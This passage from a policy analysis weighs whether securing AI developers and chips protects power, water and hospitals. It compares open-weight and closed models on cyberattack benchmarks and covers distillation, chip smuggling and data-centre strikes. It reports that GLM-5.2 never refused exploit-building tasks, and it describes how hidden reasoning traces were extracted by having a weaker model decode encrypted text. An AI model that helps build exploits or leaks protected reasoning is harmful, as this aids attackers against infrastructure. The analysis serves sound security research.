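Even an unaltered model may help attackers. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated malicious purpose.

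Open-weight models are also cheap to run. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cost of one long attack on a simulated network at about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight Chinese models.

The largest models need a lot of hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so a user has to buy or rent many specialised chips to run it. A thief would need just as many to run a stolen closed model of the same size. Both would also do better with more chips. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, found that models got further in simulated attacks the more computing they used, with no sign of levelling off.

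What sets the stolen model apart is that it is newer and more capable.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Testers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the time between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability. In October 2025 it put the average lag at three months, and in May 2026 it put the average since January at four months.

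AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyberattacks comes from two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, some within reach of a data analyst and others suited to a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the second, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

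In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months on an index made up only of cyber tests.

| Tester and date | Open-weight model | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
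| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

These figures don't make clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so by its own tests open-weight models had caught up somewhat by July. Epoch AI's longer figure for October may reflect a real change or just different tests. The estimated lag can depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks and about eight months behind on CAISI's broader set, according to the website Signal and Syntax.

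The true lag may be longer than most of these numbers. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost half, possibly because developers can train, deliberately or not, on public questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

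The lag may be shorter for some kinds of work. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep rated GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. AISI also says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it didn't tune its set-up to get their best performance.

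These lags are also an imperfect guide to the protected lead. Each lag measures how long the best free model took to match an older closed model, but no free model has yet matched the newest closed one. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model 3.4 months older. The best closed model had already reached 60, and it was still unknown how long a free model would take to reach that score.

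A theft would matter most after a sudden jump in capability like the one Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI warned that its July figures don't predict whether open-weight models will make a similar jump.

### What Kimi K3 could and could not do

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published its weights. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

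*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also gives results for ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn recent flaws in the Chrome browser into attacks. It uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choice, which can give the attacker control of the target. The best models did this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did it for none. Kimi K3's overall score, which also counts partial progress, was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

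Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, but if Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, nine independent attempts would give it a 61% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^9), about the same as one attempt with a closed model that succeeds 60% of the time.

Whether an attacker gets nine attempts depends on the target. The simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network with people watching, an early failure might get the attacker thrown out. A stolen frontier model would therefore add the most against well-monitored targets. If nobody is watching a small utility's network, an attacker using a free model may get as many attempts as they need.

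Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of basic security knowledge. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on Irregular's set of multi-stage attack challenges. Closed models began solving them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one. On harder research into real software, it made progress but produced no verified results.

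Three months later, in October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 to make. The task is similar to ExploitBench, which also gives the model the fix but uses a different browser. If GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview in this kind of work, it did so roughly six months after Mythos Preview was announced. A hospital that installs updates late is now exposed to such attacks whether or not anyone steals a frontier model.

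### Planning attacks on industrial systems

The Frenos tests described earlier show the largest gap relevant to infrastructure. The three best models scored about 90%, and the best open-weight model scored 36.2%. Yeni Şafak reports that the top three were all commercial models and that the results come from 2,520 attempts in simulated environments.

Frenos sells security, so it benefits from alarming results. It also withheld the names of the models, which makes the tests hard for others to check. Its co-founder told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple harness and that a better one could have raised the scores. A better harness might help the weaker models most, since they have more room to improve, but Frenos did not test this.

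The gap may also matter less to an expert than to a novice. Attackers can plan on their own computers, where a failure alerts nobody. If the open-weight model's failures were independent, five attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one workable plan (1 − 0.638^5). An expert could pick out the workable plan, but a novice might not be able to, so a model that is right nine times in ten would be much more useful to a novice. But a novice is unlikely to steal a guarded model, and would benefit mainly if the thief shared it or someone leaked it.

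Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to industrial sabotage is a lack of knowledge about the physical process. The Iranian-affiliated group that has attacked American controllers since March needed no exploit, because it could use the manufacturers' own software to open ordinary connections to exposed devices. A stolen model would add nothing to that step, but it might help an intruder work out which settings would do the most damage.

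### Distilling a closed model

Distillation trains one model, called the student, on answers from another, called the teacher. A developer may then improve the student through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and training makes the approaches that worked more likely.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models and that OpenAI offers customers tools for it. The dispute is over using it to copy other companies' models without permission. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese AI companies were copying American frontier models this way.

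A model's reasoning is especially valuable to someone trying to copy the model. Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, and this reasoning trace can contain information that the answer leaves out. Closed developers usually show customers only a summary of the trace. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much the full trace adds. OpenAI started each training run from the same student model. Some students learned from what customers normally see, which is final answers, reasoning summaries and the model's use of tools. Others also got the teacher model's exact reasoning traces.

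*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the training material covered coding and defensive security work. Student models that saw the exact reasoning traces generally did better on cyber tests. The advantage persisted after reinforcement learning when the students had more computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. A rival could therefore learn skills useful for attacks without asking the teacher model for help with an attack, which would make the copying harder to spot. But the experiment compared students with each other, so it doesn't show how close any of them came to the teacher.

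OpenAI has made the reasoning traces much harder to extract. Its automated attacks recovered the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. At the lower rate, a copier would need 270 times as many attempts to get the same number of traces, which would be easier to notice. The success rate for attacks on the reasoning behind the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and outsiders may find methods that it didn't try.

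Outsiders have extracted models' hidden reasoning before. Some developers send customers this reasoning in encrypted form, and the customers' software returns it with the next request. In the summer, researchers gave the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain language. Tom's Hardware reports that this worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google until the companies changed their systems. In July, OpenAI also stopped a campaign in which more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract reasoning. OpenAI linked the campaign's core participants to Moonshot, but did not say how often the requests succeeded.

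Protecting the reasoning traces may not be enough to prevent copying. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of such defences stop too early, because they measure the student model straight after distillation, when a real copier would keep training it. After reinforcement learning, some defences that had seemed effective failed. Data easily available to anyone from current services improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did.

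This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that the full traces kept their advantage. The results may differ because OpenAI tested cyber skills while Javaheri and colleagues tested reasoning. The two teams may also have used different amounts of reinforcement learning, and O'Shei describes OpenAI's as lightweight. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, the fall to 0.2% closes one route, but anyone with enough accounts and chips can still use another that is almost as good.

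It is still unclear how much distillation has contributed to the best open-weight models. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Researchers gave several open-weight models the first few words of closed models' reasoning. Kimi K3 continued in strikingly similar ways to the closed models and a DeepSeek model did not, but the researchers said this could not prove distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at building exploits. A closed model that refuses exploit requests provides few examples for training another model, although OpenAI's experiment suggests that harmless examples transfer some of the skill.

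Stealing a model gives an attacker its full ability on the first day. Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the original's answers, is slower and less certain. The result depends partly on how many answers the attacker can collect and how much computing they have for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Most criminals lack the means to do this, but a foreign developer has them, and if it releases the student's weights, any criminal can use the model.

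### Whether keeping models internal would lengthen the lead

A developer could try to prolong its lead by using its best models only inside the company, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't query. A model without customers is also easier to isolate (see the section on model security).

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and sells access from April, and a free model matches it in October. The published lag, counted from April, would be six months. But the weights are worth stealing as soon as they exist, and a thief who copied them in January would have a nine-month lead. If the developer never sold access, and rivals therefore took two months longer to catch up, the thief's lead would grow to 11 months.

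Keeping a model internal makes theft less likely but more rewarding. The published lags count from release, so they understate what a thief could gain from an unreleased model.

The extra time may be short if only one developer holds back its model. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed close behind Mythos. If one company keeps its model internal while another sells one that is almost as good, copiers will distil the one on sale. The extra time would be much longer only if several developers held back together, and each would lose sales to any company that sold its model anyway.

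Defenders would lose access too. Outside testers might not see the model either, which would give governments less warning of what thieves or rivals might soon be able to do. Managed access would avoid some of these problems, but every added user is another possible route for distillation.

### How long the lead is likely to last

The best-supported current estimate of the protected lead for cyberattacks is four to seven months. The lead could be close to a year if private tests are more accurate than public ones, or if the thief takes a model months before its release. In the worked comparison, the two options saved the same amount at a lead of 12 months, which only the highest estimates approach. On these numbers, theft alone would not usually justify putting developers first, although the other inputs to that comparison are just as uncertain.

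The lead also varies with the task. It is close to zero for breaking into a pump controller that has a default password, since that takes no AI. For finding flaws in ordinary software, a free model with a good harness may already be nearly as useful as a stolen one. The lead is probably longest for long operations against well-defended networks, where one mistake can end the attack. States are the attackers most likely to attempt these operations and to succeed in stealing a model.

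Another jump like the one in April or better defences against distillation could widen the lead, especially if Chinese developers also kept delaying their open-weight releases. Cheaper training and better harnesses would narrow it. Any developer at the frontier could also end the lead suddenly by publishing its weights, however well the others guard theirs.

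## What protecting data centres and chip supply achieves

People who would secure AI developers first usually want to protect data centres and the chip supply as well, partly because nobody can use a stolen model without chips. But protecting them can mean four different things:

- Stopping theft, so that nobody copies the model weights out of a data centre.
- Stopping sabotage, so that an attack on a data centre, whether with software or explosives, doesn't shut it down or ruin its work.
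- Stopping tampering, so that nobody alters chips between the factory and the data centre.
- Denying chips to people who would use them to run stolen or open-weight models.

A government can achieve one of these and fail at the others. SL5's shielded rooms, for example, would make theft much harder but wouldn't stop a drone attack or chip smuggling.

### What a thief needs to run a stolen model

A model that takes up 1 terabyte fits in the memory of one current server. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory and a standard server holds eight chips, for a total of 2.3 terabytes. The model fills less than half of that, and the rest is free for the text it is working on. Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would need only two such servers.

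A 1-terabyte model can also run on older chips. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them holds 640 gigabytes and the model needs two servers. In an American smuggling case, the defendant allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. If those were standard eight-chip servers, two would cost about $563,000, which is within the $1 million budget that RAND's scale assigns to a criminal syndicate. Renting the same chips for a few weeks would cost far less.

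Chip controls therefore can't stop a thief from running a single copy of the model, but they can limit how much work the thief gets out of it. An agent is a copy of the model that works through a long task on its own. If one server could run ten agents at a useful speed, which is an invented figure, running 10,000 at once would take 1,000 servers with 8,000 chips. At the price above, the servers would cost $281 million, and newer ones cost more.

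For the multiplier argument, this means that chip denial limits the scale of attacks but doesn't prevent access to the capability. In the earlier comparison, a thief with only enough chips for a tenth of the attacks would do about a tenth of the damage, so preventing the theft would save $1.8 billion instead of $18 billion.

A shortage of chips also limits attackers who use open-weight models, so it still helps after such a model has caught up. If the shortage prevented 10% of the damage throughout the 36 months in that comparison, it would save $36 billion, as much as hardening would.

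Attackers with few chips can often just take longer. An attack on AISI's simulated network using GLM-5.2 cost $46. At that price, one attempt against each of 10,000 utilities would cost $460,000. If each attempt kept an agent busy for a day, 100 agents on ten servers could finish in 100 days. A slower campaign would let later targets learn from the first victims, but only if somebody noticed the early attacks and warned the rest. Denying chips to attackers does more to hinder those who need many attempts in a short time, and most to hinder states that want to train new models.

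### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. It added up allegations of chips being diverted on their way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for false claims and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each probably sold, which gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of it, a range based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are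 detected. The public allegations alone come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, although courts have not yet tested most of them.

Other estimates suggest a similar scale. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares customs records for 2024 and 2025, in which China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but the records don't prove it.

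Prosecutors have become more active. In March 2026 American authorities charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, and he pleaded not guilty. In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers with B300 chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The Taiwanese prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure". On 1 October American authorities arrested the man accused of buying the 27 servers, whose shipments they value at more than $300 million in total.

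He allegedly sent the servers to China in 2023 and 2024, so the buyers may have had two years' use of them before the arrest. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Nvidia considers smuggled chips a poor basis for a data centre because it refuses to support or repair them. That is a handicap for someone running thousands of chips, but not for someone with one server.

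China could equip the hypothetical force of 10,000 agents with smuggled chips alone. The force would need 8,000 B300s, each with a little over twice the computing power of an H100. Together, they would provide about 3% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China.

Attackers can also rent chips. Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China. Criminals in countries that export controls don't cover can buy or rent chips, so restrictions aimed at China barely affect them. To deny chips to criminals, governments would have to make cloud companies check who their customers are and what they run, and even then a criminal might use a stolen account.

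### Checking where chips are

Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the chips, but smugglers have learned to deceive them. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen cites an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached the copies to other machines before an inspection.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way to check a chip's location without a visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply,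 but can't make it seem nearer. Malaysia is well over 1,000 kilometres from mainland China, so timing replies to a server in Malaysia could show whether a chip was still in the region.

The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove which chip it is. Scher and Thiergart consider this key the main weakness, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer in the chip's place. Manufacturers would probably need to make chips harder to tamper with first. They could build the check into new chips, or add a second processor beside existing ones. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips.

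Such checks would make large-scale smuggling harder, but they fit the multiplier argument poorly. Scher and Thiergart designed their proposals for treaties between states, where the worry is that thousands of chips will be used to train a new model, and they suggest that inspectors might ignore sites with only a few chips. Someone could run a stolen model on one server at such a site. A location check also doesn't show what a chip is being used for, so a criminal could rent chips in an approved country without being detected by it.

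### Few factories, many customers

Tracking chips is feasible because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres.

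The same concentration makes tampering and disruption more dangerous, because tampering at one factory or server maker might affect many customers at once. Someone who altered a chip's built-in software, or added a component to a server, could later use it to leak encryption keys or shut the machine down. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, also warns that a hostile supplier could ship slightly impure materials, which would ruin many of the chips made from them.

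There is much less public evidence of tampering with AI chips than of smuggling, but the smuggling cases suggest where the supply chain is weak. If the charges in Taiwan are true, insiders at a chip designer and a server maker could send 130 servers to the wrong country. People with such access might also be able to let someone alter a server, though nobody has accused these defendants of that.

Tampering with chips is mainly a way to steal or sabotage, so the benefit of preventing it depends on what the chips will be used for. In a developer's research cluster, preventing tampering protects model weights and training, while in a cloud data centre that keeps hospital records it also protects patients.

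### The attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI says nobody had used physical force against a public cloud before.

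AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so the region can keep running if one zone fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several large banks, two payment companies and a ride and delivery service suffered disruptions.

Repairs have been slow. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS said in September it couldn't recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, counted more than 130 computing services still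 disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored at each.

Reports of later strikes are less certain. In April the Financial Times reported another hit on AWS in Bahrain, citing one person familiar with the situation. The interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's site after an Iranian attack but didn't name the company (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon infrastructure there with cruise missiles, but Altawell (2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*) could not verify this.

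Iran said it attacked the data centres because AWS supports the American military. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work, and suggests Iran also wanted to scare off investment and disrupt daily life. Other data centres could become targets for the same reasons, whether or not they hold a frontier model.

Data centres have fences, guards and cameras designed to keep out intruders, not missiles, as AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out. Much of the essential equipment also stands outside the server halls. An expert quoted in Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) says an attacker who disables enough of the cooling units can take a site offline without touching the servers. Emirati officials have suggested building underground or placing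 drone defences nearby. AI data centres already cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, so the added expense might be bearable, but neither measure would stop anyone from copying model weights over a network.

The sites in the Gulf were ordinary cloud data centres, and civilians suffered because their banks relied on them. If the drones had hit a cluster that only trained new models, its owner would have lost money and time, but the public might hardly have noticed. Protection against sabotage therefore helps civilians much more at some data centres than at others. Customers' own precautions also mattered, since those with copies in another region recovered much sooner than AWS did.

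### Shared power lines and water pipes

Data centres depend on the electricity grid, so some spending on civilian infrastructure also protects them. ARI, which wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, considers transmission the most vulnerable part of data centres' power supply. Large transformers are often lightly guarded, and a successful attack on one could take a data centre offline for months. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power. They also need fibre connections, which often run along the same routes as power lines, so one fire or excavator can cut both.

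Suppose a substation supplies a town, its hospital and a data centre. A spare transformer would protect all three, but a stronger fence around the data centre would protect only the data centre. Fewer measures would protect all three if the data centre had its own substation or generated its own power.

An arson attack in Berlin shows how opposition to AI can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. On 3 January 2026, someone burned cables connected to a power station, cutting off electricity to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses, many of them for four days. Some hospitals ran on emergency generators. A statement claiming responsibility cited AI's energy demands, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure*, although nobody has confirmed who wrote it.

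Data centres can also endanger the grid, because their protective equipment may disconnect them automatically when the power supply is disturbed. If many disconnect at once, power stations suddenly produce more electricity than is needed, which ARI warns can destabilise a regional grid. Better controls on how data centres disconnect would therefore also protect homes and hospitals.

Data centres' dependence on water varies more. Many cool their machines by evaporating water, often from the public supply. If an attack on the local utility cut the pressure, such a site might have to slow down or stop, unless it had its own tank or another way to cool. AWS says its data centres have redundant water supplies. Sites that circulate the same water in a closed loop would be less exposed. Securing a utility's pump controller may help keep a nearby data centre running, but this benefit is small compared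 with keeping the town supplied.

When there isn't enough power for everyone, data centres and hospitals compete for it. A grid operator would have good reason to cut off a training cluster before a hospital, because a developer can save a training run and resume it later, while a patient on a ventilator needs power continuously. The operator should check first, though, whether the hospital's records are in a data centre on the same line as the cluster.

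### The argument for leaving clusters open to sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose proposals on chips and model weights Toner criticises, also see a benefit in the vulnerability of data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state far ahead in AI could dominate its rivals or lose control of its own system, and that rivals would find either prospect intolerable. The rivals could sabotage its AI projects, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. If every leading state expects this, none can count on winning a race, so each has less reason to start one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

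If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that the threat of sabotage deters states from racing ahead in AI, hardening data centres against sabotage could be dangerous. A state whose data centres were safe from its rivals would have less to fear from racing ahead, and a rival might attack before the hardening was finished. The argument does not apply to theft, since they want model weights secured against terrorists and other non-state groups.

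Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. A state would have to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, when its progress might be hard to judge from outside. The state could act too late, or attack a project that posed no threat. A company could also make a breakthrough using better methods, with no unusual activity at its data centres.

The effect of a strike is also uncertain. The damage in the Gulf has lasted more than six months, which suggests an attack could delay a project considerably. But most AWS customers had resumed work elsewhere, and a developer with spare chips and copies of its weights could do the same. Scher and Thiergart expect improved methods to let many smaller data centres train a model together, which would give a saboteur more sites to hit. The Gulf strikes also came during an open war, so they are weak evidence of whether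 a state would bomb a rival's data centre in peacetime and risk starting a war.

A developer also can't easily leave a cluster open only to rival states. An intruder with enough access to corrupt a training run may also be able to copy the weights. In RAND's terms, the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would need security that stops criminals and insiders but not the best state operations. The line between these groups is moving as AI makes small teams more capable.

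Defences against hackers would still leave a data centre exposed to missiles, so they might preserve the deterrent while removing a rival's covert options. Sabotage could then become rarer, because a rival would hesitate to commit an act of war, or more violent when it did occur. An attacker might also strike the power plant that supplies the data centre, which would cut off electricity to homes and hospitals as well.

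The deterrence strategy rated most important in the survey by Gekker and colleagues has the opposite aim, to protect AI assets from other states. Scher and Thiergart offer another way to restrain a race, in which countries agree on limits and inspect each other's data centres. Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but most other verification methods need years of research.

The argument for leaving data centres vulnerable is too speculative to justify neglecting their ordinary security. It is a better reason not to rush to build bunkers and missile defences for training clusters, which few civilians depend on directly.

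### Which aims protect civilians

Preventing model theft does the most to protect power, water and hospitals from AI-enabled attacks, because it keeps the model from the thief. That protection lasts only until a freely available model is as capable. Preventing sabotage protects the public directly where banks, hospitals or emergency services rely on a data centre. Where a data centre only trains models, preventing sabotage mainly protects the company's investment and its country's lead in AI.

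US export controls on chips also mainly protect a national lead. They can slow a rival's AI research, which takes far more chips than running one stolen model, but they do little to stop a criminal who needs only two servers to run that model. Measures against tampering mostly benefit frontier developers for now, because they have the most valuable secrets on their chips, but hospitals and utilities will benefit more as they move their work to the same cloud companies.

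A government that secures AI developers and chips first in order to protect its hospitals should start with the model weights and the cloud services those hospitals use. It could justify missile defences for training clusters and a wider search for smuggled chips as part of its competition with other states, and pay for them from the budget for that competition.

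## How much harm attacks on power, water and hospitals can do

No cyberattack on power, water or hospitals has yet caused catastrophic harm, meaning mass deaths or damage near $100 billion. The worst blackouts hackers have caused lasted hours. The water attacks of July 2026 interrupted supplies, but officials have not confirmed any widespread contamination. Researchers attribute dozens of deaths to attacks on hospitals. Attackers caused all of this harm with ordinary tools. The multiplier argument depends on a stolen model making much worse attacks possible.

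### Power

The best-known grid attacks were in Ukraine. In December 2015, a Russian military unit got into the control systems of several electricity distributors and switched off substations, leaving more than 200,000 people without power for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. A year later, hackers cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. Investigators later concluded that the hackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that the grid might damage itself when staff restored power, but that part of the attack failed.

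On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. They damaged the equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating power. At the heat and power plant, software designed to destroy data failed to interrupt the heating. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) relays a report by The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers caused a British power plant to shut down for four days in the summer of 2026. Britain's wider power supply was unaffected.

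The United States has so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the British research organisation GovAI, estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage, which is 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The Ukrainian case gives a similar ratio. If 200,000 people lost power for six hours, they lost 1.2 million person-hours of electricity. A hundred million people without power for a week would lose 16.8 billion, or 14,000 times as many.

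GovAI's figures imply damage of about $143 per person per day. That looks reasonable when compared roughly with the blackout that accidents and software faults caused in the northeastern United States and Canada in August 2003. About 50 million people lost power, most of them for a day or two, at an estimated cost of $4 billion to $10 billion, or about $40 to $200 per person per day.

An older scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge is much more expensive. In it, hackers cut off power to 93 million people for about four days, causing $243 billion in direct and indirect losses (Fortune, 2015), or some $650 per person per day. In a version where attackers disabled twice as many generators, the cost rose to $1 trillion. At $650 per person per day, a week-long blackout would need to affect only about 22 million people to do $100 billion of damage. The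 size of blackout that would count as a catastrophe is therefore uncertain by a factor of four or five.

GovAI examined two ways to cause its scenario. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascade, in which one failure overloads the next part of the grid, and then keep the power from coming back. It found no single technical obstacle that would stop either. The main constraint seems to be organisation, because attackers would have to combine many skills against dozens or hundreds of targets. One cascade would be unlikely to take down the whole country, because the continental United States has more than 7,000 power plants spread across three separate grids, according to CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*.

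Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that hacked digital thermostats could switch on and off together, causing surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. An attacker who could do this would not have to break into any utility. But they don't model such an attack, and grids have protective devices meant to disconnect equipment before a surge destroys it.

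According to GovAI, the leading states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but outside an active conflict the prospect of retaliation would probably restrain them. Less skilled attackers can't do it now, and an AI system that enabled them to would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. GovAI therefore thinks a $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed at the grid alone. It considers a $10 billion attack qualitatively easier and a more useful warning threshold. The 2003 blackout cost up to $10 billion even though nobody was trying to prolong it.

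*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models a smaller attack that cuts power to about 1 million customers of a utility like Duke Energy's Carolinas business. The attacker wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without making retaliation certain. The study places the utility's defences near the boundary between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale, although RAND designed the scale for protecting model weights.

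### Water

In late 2023, attackers got into a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The controller still had its factory password, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. American agencies later counted at least 75 hacked controllers of the same make across the country, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems, and linked the attackers to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

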